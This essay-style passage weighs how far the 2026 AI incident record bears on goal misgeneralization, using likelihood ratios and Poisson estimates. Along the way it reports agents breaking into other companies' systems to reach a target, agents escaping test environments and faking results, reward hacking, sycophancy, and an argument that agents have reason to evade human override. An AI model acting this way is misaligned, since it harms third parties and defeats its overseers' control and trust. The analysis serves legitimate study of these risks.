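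Another difficulty is that the agents' ultimate goal was usually the one they had been given, or one close to it. The CoinRun agent revealed that it had the wrong goal by ignoring the coin. An agent that breaks into a company to get a flag is still pursuing the flag, but it gives the wrong weight to everything else. Its behavior in a single incident fits both a misgeneralized goal ("get the flag by any means") and the right goal with a missing constraint.

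The pattern is fairly close to what Hägele and colleagues predicted for faulty rewards, which they treated as an exception. If the Hugging Face attack grew out of training that rewarded passing scores too crudely, it belongs under $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ and is consistent with their theory. But it is evidence against the broader idea that agents are too disorganized to pursue an unwanted aim for long.

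### Missing denominators

Most of the incidents of 2026 involved agents with technical skills, real tools and little supervision, as the exposure explanation predicted. But companies and outside researchers were also looking hardest at those agents, and one discovery led to others. For example, the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access. These choices make the tests unreliable for estimating how often such agents would do harm in ordinary products. They matter less for judging what the agents were trying to do, because a filter that blocks an attack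 does not change the agent's aim.

The tasks themselves may have distorted the aims more. A hacking exercise tells an agent to break into something, so that agent is more likely to attack the wrong system than one doing someone's taxes. If the target is impossible, the agent also has no legitimate way to reach it. An agent that follows the rules whenever an honest solution exists would therefore look dangerous in ExploitGym, even though it would look harmless in most office work.

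The prediction concerns a ratio, and nobody has measured it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. To know whether the mix is changing, we would also need the number of ordinary blunders that comparable agents made over the same period, and both figures for earlier agents. If agents caused 10 goal failures and 1,000 competence failures in one year, then 44 and 4,400 in the next, goal failures would have more than quadrupled but the mix would be the same. AISI's account gives a total of 122 runs, but not the number of those in which an agent simply made a mistake.

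## How strongly does the skew count against goal misgeneralization?

People already draw conclusions about wrong goals from the recorded incidents, even without a proper count of ordinary mistakes. Simple probability shows how far the incidents support those conclusions, which depends on the exact claim about goal misgeneralization.

### Three claims

Someone worried about goal misgeneralization may believe that it occurs in current systems, that it would be common in capable, long-running agents, or that it would lead to catastrophe. A person can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the other two.

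The incident record hardly bears on whether goal misgeneralization occurs, because one good example establishes that it does, however many other incidents are caused by mistakes. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two experiments with results like CoinRun's. In one, agents learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents navigated competently to the wrong place. In the other, agents used keys to open chests, and training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, though half were now useless.

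The evidence from language models is less clear. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave broadly. Researchers have produced this effect by training models on harmful advice, examples of reward hacking and even unpopular aesthetic tastes. Training on harmful advice is a poor test of goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training signal. Training on unpopular tastes is a better test, because the data contains no harmful behavior.

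The incident record could be evidence about how common misgeneralization would be in capable agents. Theory mostly shows that things can go wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues about reward hacking. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change in the agent's policy improves its performance on one while worsening it on the other. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that act at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The result is weaker when the agent has a limited set of policies. Either way, a proof that a bad policy exists doesn't show that training will find it.

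The claim about catastrophe also requires that pursuing the wrong goal would harm a great many people, that the agent could get around resistance, and that the people in charge would fail to stop it. *The Veto Variable* supports part of this by treating human override as an obstacle to an agent whatever its goal is. An agent with a slightly wrong version of a benign goal would then have a reason to avoid being overruled. We can't test this properly with the incident record, because none of the systems in it could have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

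The incident record therefore affects estimates of catastrophic risk mainly by changing how common we expect wrong goals to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that wrong goals would be common in capable agents, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 5%. If this person lowers the first estimate from 50% to 25% because of the record, the chance of catastrophe by this route falls to 2.5%, while the 10% estimate stays the same.

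Commentary on the agent incidents of 2026 tends to treat these claims as one. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, says that arguments about losing control that were once theoretical "are now being borne out by reality", but also that the incidents have not caused significant damage. The Indian Express, in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, asks how far the same incidents support the stronger claim that more capable systems may become hard to control. The incidents are good evidence that some agents will break rules to finish a task, but much weaker evidence of catastrophe, because they don't show what a system would do if nobody could stop it.

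### When finding nothing is evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds you started with by this ratio gives the odds you should end up with:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid O)}{P(H_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(O \mid H_1)}{P(O \mid H_2)}.$$

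A ratio of 1 changes nothing. A ratio of 20 turns even odds into odds of 20 to 1.

The observation can be that a search found nothing. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, give the example of someone who looks for their keys on a bookshelf, sees only books, and concludes that the keys are elsewhere. Suppose a careful look would reveal the keys 95% of the time if they were on the shelf. Seeing only books then has a probability of 5% if the keys are there and 100% if they aren't, a ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the keys being elsewhere. A glance from across a dark room might reveal them only 10% of the time, which would make the ratio 100 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1.

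Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in a passage quoted by Econlib that absence of evidence is always some evidence of absence, but how strong it is depends on how likely the cause was to produce the evidence. He gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils rarely form, so a missing fossil is only weak evidence that the animal never lived.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) uses likelihood ratios to analyze the fossil case. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one must therefore count against that hypothesis, but only very slightly if such fossils seldom form and people have searched little of the rock.

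Sober also discusses a fishing example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington. A man fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide, catches nothing shorter than two inches, and concludes that the sea contains nothing shorter. His net would have caught no shorter fish whether the sea was full of them or had none, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the catch is no evidence about small fish.

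The AI Incident Database can include a goal failure if it causes harm and somebody recognizes it, and up to eight incidents carry the relevant label. The scarcity of goal failures in the database is therefore some evidence that they are rare. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances wrong goals had to do harm and how often people would have recognized the result as a goal failure.

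### Correcting the recorded odds

The labels on the AI Incident Database give at most 8 goal failures to 253 competence failures. To estimate the true odds, we divide the recorded odds by the detection ratio, $d$. The share of goal failures among the two kinds together is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{8/d}{8/d + 253}.$$

Nobody has measured $d$, so the values below are only illustrative.

| Assumed detection ratio | Corrected odds, goal to competence | Share of goal failures |
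|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 253 | about 3% |
| 0.1 | 80 to 253 | about 24% |
| 0.01 | 800 to 253 | about 76% |

The small number of incidents adds much less uncertainty than the choice of detection ratio. If chance were the only source of error in the count of eight, the underlying average would probably lie between about 3.5 and 16, and the share in the first row between about 1% and 6%. Changing the detection ratio moves the share from 3% to 76%. Another thousand incidents collected in the same way would make the count more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

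How biased and toxic systems are classified also matters a lot. Counting half of those incidents as goal failures gave 118 goal failures and 358 competence failures. Goal failures would then make up about 25% of the two kinds combined with no correction for detection, and about 77% with a detection ratio of 0.1.

However, these shares cover every kind of goal failure, including reward hacking. If one goal failure in ten were goal misgeneralization (another invented number), it would account for only about 2.4 percentage points of the 24% in the table.

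The correction also fails when the recorded number is zero, because zero divided by 0.01 is still zero. The recorded number could be zero here, since eight is only an upper limit and none of the incidents examined so far is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. So we need another way to judge what an empty record means.

### What zero clear cases would mean

An empty record is surprising only if we expected some cases. The expected number of recorded cases is

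$$\lambda = N \times r \times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions that count as relevant exposure, $r$ is the rate of harmful goal misgeneralization per session, and $q$ is the chance that such a case enters the record under the right description. For rare events that happen independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing $k$ cases:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}, \qquad P(0) = e^{-\lambda}.$$

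The inputs in the table are all illustrative. The first row assumes a million relevant sessions and a 30% chance that each case is recorded correctly. Under the "common" hypothesis, one case occurs per 100,000 sessions, so we would expect ten cases, three of them recorded. Under the "rare" hypothesis, one case occurs per million sessions, so we would expect 0.3 recorded cases. The second row uses the same rates but assumes either a tenth as many sessions or a tenth of the chance that each case is recorded correctly.

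| | Expected cases if common | Expected cases if rare | Chance of zero if common | Chance of zero if rare | Ratio favoring "rare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3 | 0.3 | 5% | 74% | about 15 to 1 |
| A tenth of the exposure or detection | 0.3 | 0.03 | 74% | 97% | about 1.3 to 1 |

For someone who starts with even odds on the two hypotheses, the empty record lowers the probability of "common" from 50% to 6% with the original inputs, but only to 43% with the reduced ones.

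We don't know which row applies. If each is equally likely, the chance of an empty record is about 40% if wrong goals are common and 86% if they are rare, so the ratio is about 2.2 to 1. That is much closer to the weak result than to the strong one, because the search may have been poor, which would easily explain an empty record even if wrong goals are common.

The Poisson formula also treats sessions as independent, which overstates the evidence when many sessions come from only a few models. Copies of a model share whatever goal its training produced, so failures should cluster. Suppose one model in ten has a misgeneralized goal and each such model would produce 30 recorded cases. The average is three cases per model, as before. But if the record covers only one model, the chance of seeing no cases is 90% instead of 5%. With ten models, it is still 35%.

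When detection is poor, one clear case of goal misgeneralization would shift the odds much more than finding no cases does. With the reduced inputs, one recorded case favors "common" by about 7.6 to 1, assuming nobody mistakes other failures for goal misgeneralization. If such mistakes would add half a case to the record on average under either hypothesis, the ratio for one apparent case falls to about 1.15 to 1. An ambiguous incident is therefore very weak evidence until somebody investigates it properly.

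### Reasons to give the record real weight

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that existing experience with AI should count for a lot. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The three founders point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and often give it new tools, yet rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone.

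Varied use matters because goal misgeneralization is supposed to appear in unfamiliar situations, so each unusual request is a small test of whether the intended goal carries over. But a model with a wrong goal need not plot to kill everyone. An accounts agent that delays invoices has a wrong goal that doesn't involve killing anyone, and a model too weak to take over the world has little reason to plot a takeover.

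The argument works better for modest wrong goals. Suppose such a goal caused visible trouble in one conversation in 100,000, and only one affected user in a thousand recognized it and reported it. A billion conversations would still produce about ten reports. AI companies also search their own logs for such cases, and outside evaluators and reporters benefit professionally from finding them. Their failure to find a particular kind of visible misbehavior is good evidence that it is rare in ordinary use.

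The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect few such cases. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so it would never run anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

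If they are right, the scarcity of goal failures is good news about the products companies release. It is weaker evidence about training, because the tests would have removed many of the wrong goals that training produced. The early tests also catch only goals that cause trouble during them. They would catch the robot that steals in its first week, but may miss one that has learned to steal only where there are no cameras. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use AI to help detect it. But GPT-4o's flattery got through OpenAI's tests without any deception.

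Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements resolved the question. On this view, experience with AI systems should change our estimate of the risk, as long as safe and dangerous systems would produce different observations.

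They returned to the subject in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which draws lessons from both an alignment failure and a security failure. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it. They also write that new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, as it should when observation can resolve uncertainty about a risk.

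In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry, but expects large effects to take decades because he sees many bottlenecks between capability and impact. This should be reassuring about the next few years, but it also makes the record of those years less informative, since the same bottlenecks would keep AI systems away from the decisions where a wrong goal could do the most harm.

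### Reasons to discount it

For most of the period the record covers, relevant exposure was low and wrong goals were easy to mistake for bugs, so the reduced inputs in the example are probably closer to the truth for those years than the original ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and that patterns in its data need further analysis to confirm. This matters most for a category with so few incidents.

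Exposure was much higher for the coding and research agents of 2025 and 2026, and people watched them more closely. If those agents had produced no goal failures, that would have been some evidence against goal misgeneralization. But they broke into other companies' systems. Goal failures have therefore appeared in the part of the record where wrong goals were most likely to be seen, although nobody has shown that these failures were goal misgeneralization.

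Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a model's insistence that it is friendly is not much evidence about its internal state, because developers train language models to imitate people and to be friendly chatbots. Similarly, a model is about equally likely to answer a recipe request politely whether or not it has a wrong goal. If a wrong goal would not have changed any of the model's polite answers, a million of them are no more evidence than one.

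Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or planning to poison everyone, but a plot is implausible without specific evidence of one. They are right that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is no reason to believe in one. But we trust the coworker because of long experience with people, including many who could have poisoned their colleagues and didn't. We have hardly any experience with AI agents that could gain a lot by doing harm. The comparison works only if hidden motives are unlikely to begin with, which is what the two sides disagree about.

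Barnett and colleagues argue separately for that low starting probability. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think this makes the result of training much more predictable, just as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

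The CoinRun agent shows the limits of this argument. Training adjusted its network directly too, but that doesn't help select the intended goal when another goal earns the same reward throughout training. Much of the disagreement is about how often this happens in commercial training, and the incident record doesn't settle it.

### Does this make the worry unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable ones about earlier systems. Appealing to selection effects can look like another way to avoid refutation, since any goal failures that turn up would confirm the worry, and if none turned up, the explanation would be that people had missed them.

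But even someone who blames an empty record on poor exposure or detection should become less confident that wrong goals are common. In the example with two possible levels of detection, suppose they start out thinking each level equally likely. An empty record should then lower their odds of "common" against "rare" by a factor of 2.2. It also follows from the arithmetic, though it may sound like an excuse, that if they still believe wrong goals are common, they should be about 94% sure that exposure or detection was poor.

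Another empty period of the same kind would lower those odds by a factor of only about 1.25, because poor detection would already be the favored explanation. This supports Barnett and colleagues' point that the worry can persist almost indefinitely if people only wait for more incident reports. Measuring exposure and detection separately would fix this, because nobody could then adjust those estimates to suit the result.

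Yudkowsky's own rule about absence of evidence also applies to both sides. Anyone who would count a clear case of goal misgeneralization as evidence for the worry has to count it as evidence against the worry when a search that could have found such a case finds none. The two need not have equal weight, since a rare discovery can be much stronger evidence than the expected failure to find one.

Several observations would lower the probability that wrong goals are common in capable agents:

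- Auditors secretly train wrong goals into some agents, find nearly all of them, and find hardly any others in agents trained the normal way.
- Agents get a real opportunity and a reason to exceed their limits, across many models, and almost always stop.
- Relevant exposure grows tenfold while investigators search just as hard, and the number of goal failures stays flat.
- Models that could have learned either the intended goal or a shortcut from realistic training data nearly always follow the intended goal when the two come apart.

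A fairly small study of this kind could provide stronger evidence than years of incident reports. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 sessions with a real opportunity for a goal failure and would catch 80% of the failures that occur. They should find about eight if such failures occur in one session in 100, but only 0.08 on average if the rate is one in 10,000. Finding none would favor the lower rate by more than 2,000 to 1, assuming the sessions covered enough different models to count as independent. A thousand more wrongful matches by face-recognition software would increase the skew but provide no evidence about agents' goals.

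The claim about catastrophe is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers must align an AI while it is weak, and that the alignment must then hold on the first try once the AI is strong enough to take over. If they are right, good results from weaker systems might not apply to stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They expect a period when AIs, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they think developers will find and fix problems during that period.

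Much of the disagreement over evidence is about whether capability will grow gradually or jump suddenly. If it grows through many intermediate stages, a long run of good behavior at each stage should steadily lower the risk estimate. If it jumps, good behavior before the jump should lower the estimate less. Difficulty in checking a claim neither makes it false nor justifies confidence in it. When two views have predicted the same observations so far, those observations don't favor either view.

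### Why there is no hidden mass in the data

The incident record isn't evidence that many goal failures have gone undetected, either. Eddington's fisherman, whose net lets small fish through, can't tell from his catch whether the sea has many small fish or none.

In the table of corrected odds, goal failures make up about 76% of the two kinds when the detection ratio is 0.01. Nearly all of that result comes from the ratio, so it is little evidence that goal failures are common. If every competence failure had been recorded, the correction would imply 800 goal failures behind the eight in the database, 792 of them unidentified. Those cases would be credible only with independent evidence that the detection ratio is that low, such as a complete search of a set of logs. It would be circular to argue that detection must be poor because so few goal failures are on record, and then that there must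 be many goal failures because detection is poor.

The second investigation of the Claude break-ins is evidence that a goal failure can look like an innocent mistake. But we can't estimate from four incidents in one company's security tests what fraction of the 253 capability failures would look different after a second investigation. That fraction might be large for agents under pressure to finish a task and close to zero for face-recognition software.

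In the Poisson example, an empty record can't strengthen the worry, however poor the search was. Someone who starts at 50% on "common" drops to 6% if the search was good and to 43% if it was poor, and would stay at 50% with no search at all. If they learn that the search was worse than they had thought, they should move back toward 50%, but not above it.
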